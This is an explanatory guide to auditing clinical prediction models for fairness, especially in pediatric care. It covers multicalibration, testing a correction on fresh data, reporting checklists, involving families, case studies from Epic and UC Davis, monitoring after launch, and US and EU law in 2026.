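A learning curve can help a developer decide whether to collect more data. It plots a model's performance in one group as the number of training patients from that group increases. If the curve is still rising, more patients should help. If it has levelled off below the other groups' curves, the gap more likely comes from the outcome or the inputs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) describes AEquity, a tool based on learning curves.

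### Correcting many groups at once

Repairing one attribute at a time can miss errors in intersectional groups. Suppose a model gives a risk of 20% to equal numbers of children in four groups, and these are the shares who have the outcome:

| | Girls | Boys | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Not Hispanic | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| All | 20% | 20% | 20% |

An auditor who checked sex and ethnicity separately would find perfect calibration, although the estimate is wrong by 10 percentage points in all four groups that combine the two.

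Multicalibration is a way to correct errors of this kind:

1. Sort each group's children into bands of estimated risk, such as 0–10% and 10–20%.
2. In each band, compare the average estimate with the share of children who had the outcome.
3. If they differ by more than a set limit, shift the estimates in that band by the difference. Skip groups that are too small.
4. Check every group again, because a child can belong to several groups and a correction for one can upset another. Stop when every difference is within the limit.

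*Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* (Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on 22,222 visits to Boston Children's Hospital by 17,938 children from June to August 2019. The models predicted which children the hospital would admit, so that staff could start looking for a bed before the doctor decided. Doctors admitted 16.3% of the children. The models used up to 155 inputs, including race, ethnicity, sex, vital signs, and tests and medicines from the first hour. The researchers also used 160,016 adult visits to another Boston hospital.

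The researchers set the limit at one percentage point and skipped groups with less than 0.1% of visits. They compared the original models with versions corrected for each attribute separately and versions corrected for combinations of race, ethnicity and sex. In each of 100 trials, they randomly assigned half the visits to training and half to testing.

They also tried a second method, which aims to reduce missed admissions during training. It works as follows:

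1. Give each patient a training weight that depends on race, ethnicity and sex.
2. Train a model with these weights, and record its overall balanced accuracy and the false negative rate of its worst group.
3. Try many sets of weights, keeping those that no other set beats on both measures.
4. Choose one of the remaining models as a compromise between the two.

Because this method targets the worst group's rate and not the gap, it gains nothing by making other groups worse. These were the average results across intersectional groups at the children's hospital:

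| | Calibration error | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.111 | 10.8% |
| Attributes corrected separately | 0.086 | Not given in the text |
| Attributes corrected together | 0.080 | 10.2% |

Correcting the attributes separately produced most of the improvement in calibration, and correcting them together added a little more. The false negative rate hardly changed. If it had fallen by the same amount in every group, the model would have missed about 22 fewer of the 3,617 admissions. The false negative rate fell more in the adult hospital, from 14.2% to 12.5%.

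Overall accuracy fell only slightly. Lett and colleagues report in their supplement that the AUROC at the children's hospital fell from 0.88 to 0.87 with either method. The area under the precision–recall curve fell slightly more, from 0.67 to 0.65 with multicalibration and to 0.64 with the second method. This drop was mainly at high thresholds, where the model flags few children.

The results for single groups are much less certain. Only one group, non-Hispanic American Indian or Alaska Native boys, had a significantly lower false negative rate when the attributes were corrected together rather than separately. Their rate fell from 13.4% to 10.3%, but the data contain only 19 visits by these boys, 10 of which led to admission. The half of the data used for testing would include about five of those admissions, so one missed admission would change the rate by about 20 percentage points. The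 p-value of 0.02 is unconvincing because all 100 trials reused the same few visits.

Small groups also limit multicalibration. In a training half of about 11,100 visits, the minimum group size of 0.1% is 11 visits. With so few, chance typically moves the admission rate by about 11 percentage points, so a one-point limit makes the method adjust to noise. The supplement confirms that models corrected under very strict limits fitted small groups in the training data but did not always do better on the test data.

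The study is evidence that the method can work, but it does not show that the method closes socioeconomic gaps, because Lett and colleagues did not group children by income or neighbourhood. Adding income bands would make the groups even smaller.

A larger problem is that the outcome, admission, depends on doctors' decisions as well as on need. At Boston Children's, doctors admitted 24% of non-Hispanic White children and 10% of non-Hispanic Black children. Some of this difference probably reflects how ill the children were, but multicalibration would reproduce all of it.

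*Deciphering the influence of demographic factors on the treatment of pediatric patients* (2025) reports that at one children's emergency department, Black children had lower odds of admission than White children with the same triage urgency (odds ratio 0.86, interval 0.80 to 0.93). This gives reason to doubt that illness alone explains the difference in admissions. Disparities were especially large among children who had public insurance, moderate deprivation or a home far from the hospital. The researchers' summary of about 340,000 visits, Cava Lab's *What Drives Disparities in Emergency Admissions?* (2025), recommends looking first for disparities in the decisions made before admission. If a hospital used a model corrected to match past admissions, it might start looking for beds later for the groups of children whom doctors had been less likely to admit.

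### Checking the repair on fresh data

Developers who try to reduce bias in a model usually report success. Gadhoumi and colleagues reviewed 35 studies published before December 2022, and 85% reported an effective reduction in bias. None had tested its method in real clinical use. The success rate is probably high partly because researchers publish the methods that worked, and partly because they test a method on the same measure it was designed to improve.

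Every fix should be tested on children whose data were not used to train the model or fit the correction. Otherwise, it can appear to work only because it was fitted to the same data. For example, if the asthma clinic set each income group's estimates to the attack rates in its own table, calibration would be perfect on that table even if half the difference were due to chance. All of a child's visits should go into the same part of the data so that no child appears in both training and testing.

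It is better to test a correction on data from a later period than on a random half of the old data. Lett and colleagues had visits from only one summer, so they could not test whether their corrections would hold in winter, when many more children come in with chest infections.

The auditor should run the old and repaired models on the same new children and compare sensitivity, false positive rate, calibration and net benefit in every group. Using the same children gives a more precise estimate of the change. Suppose 200 lower-income children have an attack, and the repaired model catches 30 whom the old one missed but misses 10 whom the old one caught. Sensitivity has risen by 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 16. Testing each model on a separate set of 200 such children would widen the interval to about 0 to 20.

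Before testing the repaired model, the clinic should decide how much improvement the worse-served group needs and how large a loss it would accept in any other group. If the repair fails, the developers will need new data to test the next attempt, because adjusting the model until it passes turns the test data into training data.

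## Reporting the audit and repeating it after the model is in use

An audit report needs enough detail for an outsider to judge whether the hospital should use the model, and for the next auditor to repeat the same checks. Suppose the asthma clinic completes half of the missing records and runs its second model silently for another year. The 2,000 new children turn out to have the same true risks as before. A short report could contain these entries, all invented:

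| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Offer a specialist review to children with an estimated risk of 15% or more. |
| Outcome | An asthma attack needing emergency care within 12 months, at this or any other hospital. |
| Groups | 1,000 higher-income and 1,000 lower-income children, by income reported by parents. Another 70 children had no reported income, and the model missed five of their nine attacks. |
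| Missing data | Records of earlier attacks are incomplete for 150 lower-income children and no higher-income children. |
| Limits | One clinic, one year. Calls to 100 families in each group found no unrecorded attacks, but up to 3.6% of the children recorded as attack-free could still have had one. |
| Acceptable gap | Six parents, two teenagers with asthma and four clinicians set two limits before seeing any results: sensitivity of at least 60% in each group, and an observed-to-expected ratio between 0.8 and 1.2. |
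| Conclusion | Use the model for a year while staff complete the remaining records, then repeat the audit. |

The results follow, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| | Higher-income | Lower-income |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an attack | 100 | 200 |
| AUROC | 0.72 (0.67–0.77) | 0.64 (0.60–0.68) |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1.00 (0.83–1.20) | 1.23 (1.09–1.39) |
| Sensitivity | 60% (50–69%) | 68% (61–74%) |
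| False positive rate | 16% (13–18%) | 39% (36–43%) |
| Positive predictive value | 30% (24–37%) | 30% (26–34%) |
| Net benefit per 1,000 | 35 (20–51) | 79 (56–102) |
| Net benefit per 1,000 of reviewing everyone | −59 | 59 |

The model meets the sensitivity limit in both groups, but only narrowly in the higher-income group, where its true sensitivity could be as low as 50%. It misses the calibration limit in the lower-income group because it still underestimates risk for the 150 children with incomplete records. The clinic can justify using the model in the meantime because it now does better in both groups than reviewing every child.

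### What the reporting guidelines ask for

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a standard checklist of 27 main items that a paper on a prediction model should report. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a standard checklist that helps readers judge the work, with 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they tested it. Both include socioeconomic status in their definitions of fairness.

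| Part of an audit report | TRIPOD+AI | PROBAST+AI |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and threshold | Intended use, users and reasons for the threshold | Does the model suit the reader's intended use? |
| Outcome | Whether researchers assessed it consistently across sociodemographic groups | Did they define and assess it in a similar way for everyone? |
| How they measured group membership | Only if it is also a predictor | Only if it is also a predictor |
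| Missing data | Amount, handling and differences between key groups | Did they handle it appropriately? |
| Performance by group | Estimates with intervals for key groups | No separate question |
| Clinical benefit | All measures used, with reasons | Did they evaluate performance appropriately, for example with net benefit? |
| Acceptable gap and who set it | Not requested | Not requested |

TRIPOD+AI also recommends reporting known health inequalities, any methods used to make the model fairer, and any recalibration for particular groups. Developers should explain how users should handle poor-quality or missing inputs, the asthma clinic's main problem.

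PROBAST+AI covers fairness in the guidance to its questions but has no separate question on it. A reader could therefore give a study a good rating even if it reported only overall results. Moons and colleagues add that the ultimate test of fairness comes when clinicians use the model in daily practice.

A completed checklist does not prove that a model is fair. Collins and colleagues say that their checklist is not a tool for judging quality, and a paper can satisfy the item on patient involvement by stating that there was none. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) offers a way to score how completely a study reports its methods. Few published models come with results by group, so better reporting alone would be a considerable improvement.

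### How families can help to set the limits

How large a gap is acceptable depends on which harms matter most, and families know some of those harms better than clinicians do. Not all researchers see involving families as essential. In the second survey for TRIPOD+AI, 69% of the panel wanted an item on patient and public involvement, just under the 70% needed, and the organisers kept it for discussion at the final meeting. In children's care, *Toward governance of artificial intelligence in pediatric healthcare* (2025) reports too little involvement of those affected and a lack of consent procedures suited to a child's age.

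Chakradeo and colleagues worked with three clinicians and three adults with type 2 diabetes to write questions that doctors can ask about an algorithm. They applied the questions to the scores for children's inflammatory bowel disease, which clinician researchers had developed mostly without input from patients. Even patients whose disease counts as mild often have fatigue, which matters a great deal to them but which clinicians often ignore. An audit that took the score as the measure of illness could not detect this fatigue. No children or parents took part, and they might well have raised other problems.

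Parents can take part without learning the names of fairness metrics. The asthma clinic could tell them that the model misses 40 of every 100 attacks in one group and 32 in the other, and ask how many unneeded reviews they would accept to catch one more attack. Using the 15% threshold treats 5.7 unneeded reviews as acceptable for each additional attack caught. If parents on hourly pay gave a much lower number, the clinic would have a reason to offer evening appointments.

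The panel should include families who rarely come to the clinic, because their children are the most likely to have incomplete records. The clinic may have to pay them for their time or meet them in the evening. Teenagers can speak for themselves. If panel members disagree, the report should describe the disagreement as well as the limit the panel chose.

### Local validation: Epic's asthma model

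Many hospitals buy their models, so they need to test them on their own patients, which is called local validation. *Effectiveness of a Vendor Predictive Model for the Risk of Pediatric Asthma* (2023) describes such a test at Children's Healthcare of Atlanta. The model, a logistic regression from the electronic health record company Epic Systems, estimates the chance of an asthma exacerbation in the next 90 days. An exacerbation is defined as an admission, an emergency visit or a course of steroids.

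The hospital first ran the model in the background. Epic then used its own software to calculate the model's accuracy on 37,915 local visits. The AUROC was 0.73, and these were the results at two thresholds:

| Score | Flagged | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more (medium risk) | 22.2% | 55.0% | 21.2% | 7.0% |
| 20 or more (high risk) | 1.2% | 8.6% | 0.9% | 20.8% |

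These figures imply that about 3% of the visits led to an exacerbation. In the allergy and lung clinics where doctors later used the score, the figure was 16% to 18%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Epic's test also covered primary care, where asthma is usually milder, and the researchers counted any prescription of oral steroids. But the difference is large enough that Epic's results may be a poor guide to the model's accuracy in those clinics. The paper does not report calibration.

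From February 2021, six volunteer doctors could see the score beside each patient's name in their schedule. The researchers compared their patients with those of other doctors in the same departments, using 36,615 visits from two years before the change and one year after it. They used a difference-in-differences design, which takes the change among the volunteers' patients and subtracts the change among the others. The adjusted effects below are in percentage points:

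| Within 90 days of a visit | Volunteers: before, after | Other doctors: before, after | Adjusted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma admission | 1.4%, 0.7% | 0.9%, 1.0% | −0.9 |
| Emergency visit | 5.8%, 5.5% | 5.5%, 6.8% | −1.4 or −2.4 |
| Oral steroids | 16.4%, 16.3% | 15.5%, 17.2% | Not significant |
| Any of these | 17.2%, 17.2% | 16.3%, 18.2% | Not significant |

The paper gives two figures for emergency visits, −2.4 in its summary and −1.4 in its main text. The unadjusted rates give −1.6, which is closer to the figure in the main text. Most of this effect comes from a rise in emergency visits among the other doctors' patients.

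The fall in admissions is promising but uncertain. It is based on only 14 admissions after the change, compared with about 30 expected at the earlier rate. The doctors chose to take part, and their patients had an unusually high admission rate beforehand, which might have fallen anyway. Their mix of patients also changed, with publicly insured children going from 62% to 56% of visits, compared with 62% to 61% for the other doctors. The researchers adjusted for insurance, but families may have differed in other ways.

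The study used race, ethnicity and insurance only to adjust its overall results, and it does not report accuracy or benefit for any ethnic or insurance group. The adjusted results show that publicly insured children had more emergency visits, but not whether the score helped them as much as it helped other children. The paper still concludes that the model was unlikely to worsen disparities by race, ethnicity or gender, though its published results do not test this.

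The team could not check accuracy by group because the software did not save the scores that doctors saw. A hospital can avoid this by requiring, as a condition of purchase, that the software store every score with its date. The doctors were also concerned that the model could not take account of care outside the hospital's system. This is worth checking by income group, because the same gap caused the invented clinic's model to miss lower-income children.

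### BE-FAIR at UC Davis

UC Davis Health in California has published a procedure that covers the whole life of a model. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) describes how specialists in population health, equity and information technology developed it over two years. They tried it on a model that estimates the risk of an unplanned admission or emergency visit in the next 12 months, so that care managers can contact patients at high risk. The nine steps are, in short:

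1. Make fairness an explicit aim from the start, and look for assumptions based on race.
2. Involve people who know the affected communities, as well as technical staff.
3. Review how the health system has treated those communities in the past.
4. Break the training data down by ethnicity, income and other characteristics, and look for gaps.
5. Choose inputs with a plausible causal link to the outcome.
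6. Compare calibration and ranking between groups, and ask patients and specialists what might explain any differences.
7. Train the staff who act on the predictions, and tell patients when a model plays a part in their care.
8. Monitor the model's performance and its effects on disadvantaged groups.
9. Address causes outside the model through education and advocacy.

Some of these steps led to practical changes. Patients said that other demands made it hard to answer the phone, so staff began calling at different times. Clinicians got a standard text explaining that a model had identified the patient for a call. An institution-wide oversight committee receives reports on the model's performance and changes in the population.

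The test covered 114,311 patients with a mean age of 43. The spread of ages suggests that many were children, but the paper gives no separate results for them. The team grouped patients by the Healthy Places Index, a California measure of neighbourhood conditions. These were the results for unplanned admissions in the two extreme quarters:

| | Least healthy areas | Healthiest areas |
|---|---|---|
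| Had an admission | 6.9% | 3.0% |
| AUROC | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Sensitivity | 46% | 27% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 4% |

Higher prevalence probably explains much of the difference in error rates. The model's estimates were too high everywhere, but less so in the least healthy areas. Patients there therefore had roughly 20% higher odds of admission than patients in the healthiest areas with the same estimate. The paper describes this as underprediction in the least healthy areas, which is true only by comparison.

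For emergency visits, sensitivity was 40% for Hispanic patients and 50% for White patients, although Hispanic patients had slightly more visits. Higher prevalence would normally raise sensitivity, so this gap deserves investigation.

The team kept its original threshold, partly because staff could make only a limited number of calls. It reports that the process improved fairness but does not compare any measure before and after. It also left out 31,470 patients with missing information, more than a fifth of the total. BE-FAIR is a useful plan for organising the work, and the team found that a part-time statistician could carry out the evaluations, but a children's hospital would still have to find out whether it narrows gaps among its own patients.

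### Monitoring after launch

How often to repeat an audit depends on how quickly outcomes accumulate. The asthma clinic sees 200 attacks a year in its lower-income group, enough to measure a sensitivity near 70% to within about 6 percentage points. Three months of data would contain 50 attacks and give a margin of about 13 points. The clinic also has to wait a year to learn whether each prediction was right, so it needs some measures that give an earlier warning:

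| When | What to check in each group |
|---|---|
| Every month | Children assessed, share flagged, missing inputs and attendance at reviews |
| Every quarter | Observed and expected attacks among children who have completed their 12 months |
| Every year | The full audit, with a new search for unrecorded attacks |

An immediate review should follow a new version of the model, a different threshold, new record software or diagnosis codes, a merger with another clinic, a change in insurance rules, a serious missed case, or an epidemic. Doctors in Atlanta asked whether the Epic model's training data were still valid after COVID-19 changed how often children had exacerbations.

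In the specimen report, the model flags 45% of lower-income children. If that share falls to 35% within a month, staff should first check whether the software has stopped receiving some of these children's records. If no records are missing, the population may have changed. More children with mild asthma, for example, would lower the share flagged without any fault in the model.

Changes in how data are recorded can be harder to spot. Suppose the hospital opens an urgent care centre, and attacks treated there no longer count as emergency visits. If lower-income families use the centre more than others, their recorded attacks will fall although their children are no healthier. A sudden drop on the day the centre opened would be a strong clue that the recording had changed, not the children's health.

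Successful treatment also changes the outcome that the model predicts. Suppose all the records are complete and a review prevents half of the attacks a child would otherwise have. In the lower-income group, the model flags 600 children and expects 200 attacks among all 1,000:

| | No reviews | All flagged families attend | Half attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks in flagged children | 180 | 90 | 135 |
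| Attacks in other children | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 90% | 82% | 87% |
| Apparent positive predictive value | 30% | 15% | 23% |

The model is equally good in all three cases, but it appears to perform worst when its use helps children most. This can make comparisons between groups misleading. Suppose every higher-income family attended, but only half of the lower-income families did. The ratios would be 0.70 for the higher-income group and 0.78 for the lower-income group. An auditor might conclude that the model worked better for the lower-income children, when they had received less help.

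Retraining the model on these data can undo the benefit. When all flagged children attend their reviews, only 15% have an attack, so a retrained model would estimate the risk for similar children at half of what it would be without reviews. Many could then fall below the threshold and lose their reviews, and their attack rate could rise again.

Reviews can change the outcomes the model predicts, so the clinic should record who attends them and keep the data from the silent year, when the model ran without affecting care, as a baseline. It can still check calibration in unflagged children, because the reviews have not changed their care. If the clinic has too few review places and fills them by lottery, the outcomes of eligible children who miss out will show the risk without a review.

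### The law in late 2026

In the US, the main law is section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal funding but does not list income as a protected characteristic. The current rule, in eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), applies this ban to the use of "patient care decision support tools", meaning any tools, automated or not, that support clinical decisions. Hospitals must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use a protected characteristic, such as race, sex or age, as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

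Most children's models use age, so this duty applies to them even if they leave out race and sex. *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a letter from the US health department (HHS), says that age is more likely than race to have a clinical purpose and may need less mitigation. It suggests asking vendors what inputs their tools use, auditing the tools in real use, and letting staff override them. HHS expects more from large hospitals than from small practices. The letter dates from January 2025, shortly before a change of administration, so it may not reflect current enforcement.

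A court struck out the rule's provisions on gender identity in October 2025, and a June notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the others remain in force. In July, HHS (2026) ended liability for disparate impact under its regulations for Title VI, the civil rights law on race, colour and national origin. Disparate impact means that a practice harms one group more than another, intentionally or not. The change took effect immediately, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026). The section 1557 rule refers to those regulations for its specific prohibitions, so the change may make it harder to challenge a model solely because its errors fall more heavily on one ethnic group. It is unclear how far the change limits the duties on decision support tools.

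A separate US transparency rule, published in January 2024, requires developers of certified health record software to tell users about the predictive models they supply, including the inputs, how the developer tried to make the model fair, and any available results from outside tests. Developers must disclose whether a model uses data on patients' social circumstances, but the rule does not make income a protected characteristic. In December 2025, the government proposed removing these requirements, so a hospital should check the current text before relying on them.

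The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, classes emergency triage systems as high-risk, along with AI in medical devices that need an outside safety assessment. Developers of high-risk systems must check their data for biases that could harm health or lead to unlawful discrimination, and must monitor the systems after sale. These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment that took effect that month postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists itself, such as triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

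The Act has no list of protected characteristics for high-risk systems and relies on other EU law to define discrimination. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights lists "social origin" and "property" but not income. The Act's ban on AI that exploits vulnerable people mentions a person's social or economic situation, but it would not normally cover a risk model just because it works less well for poorer children.
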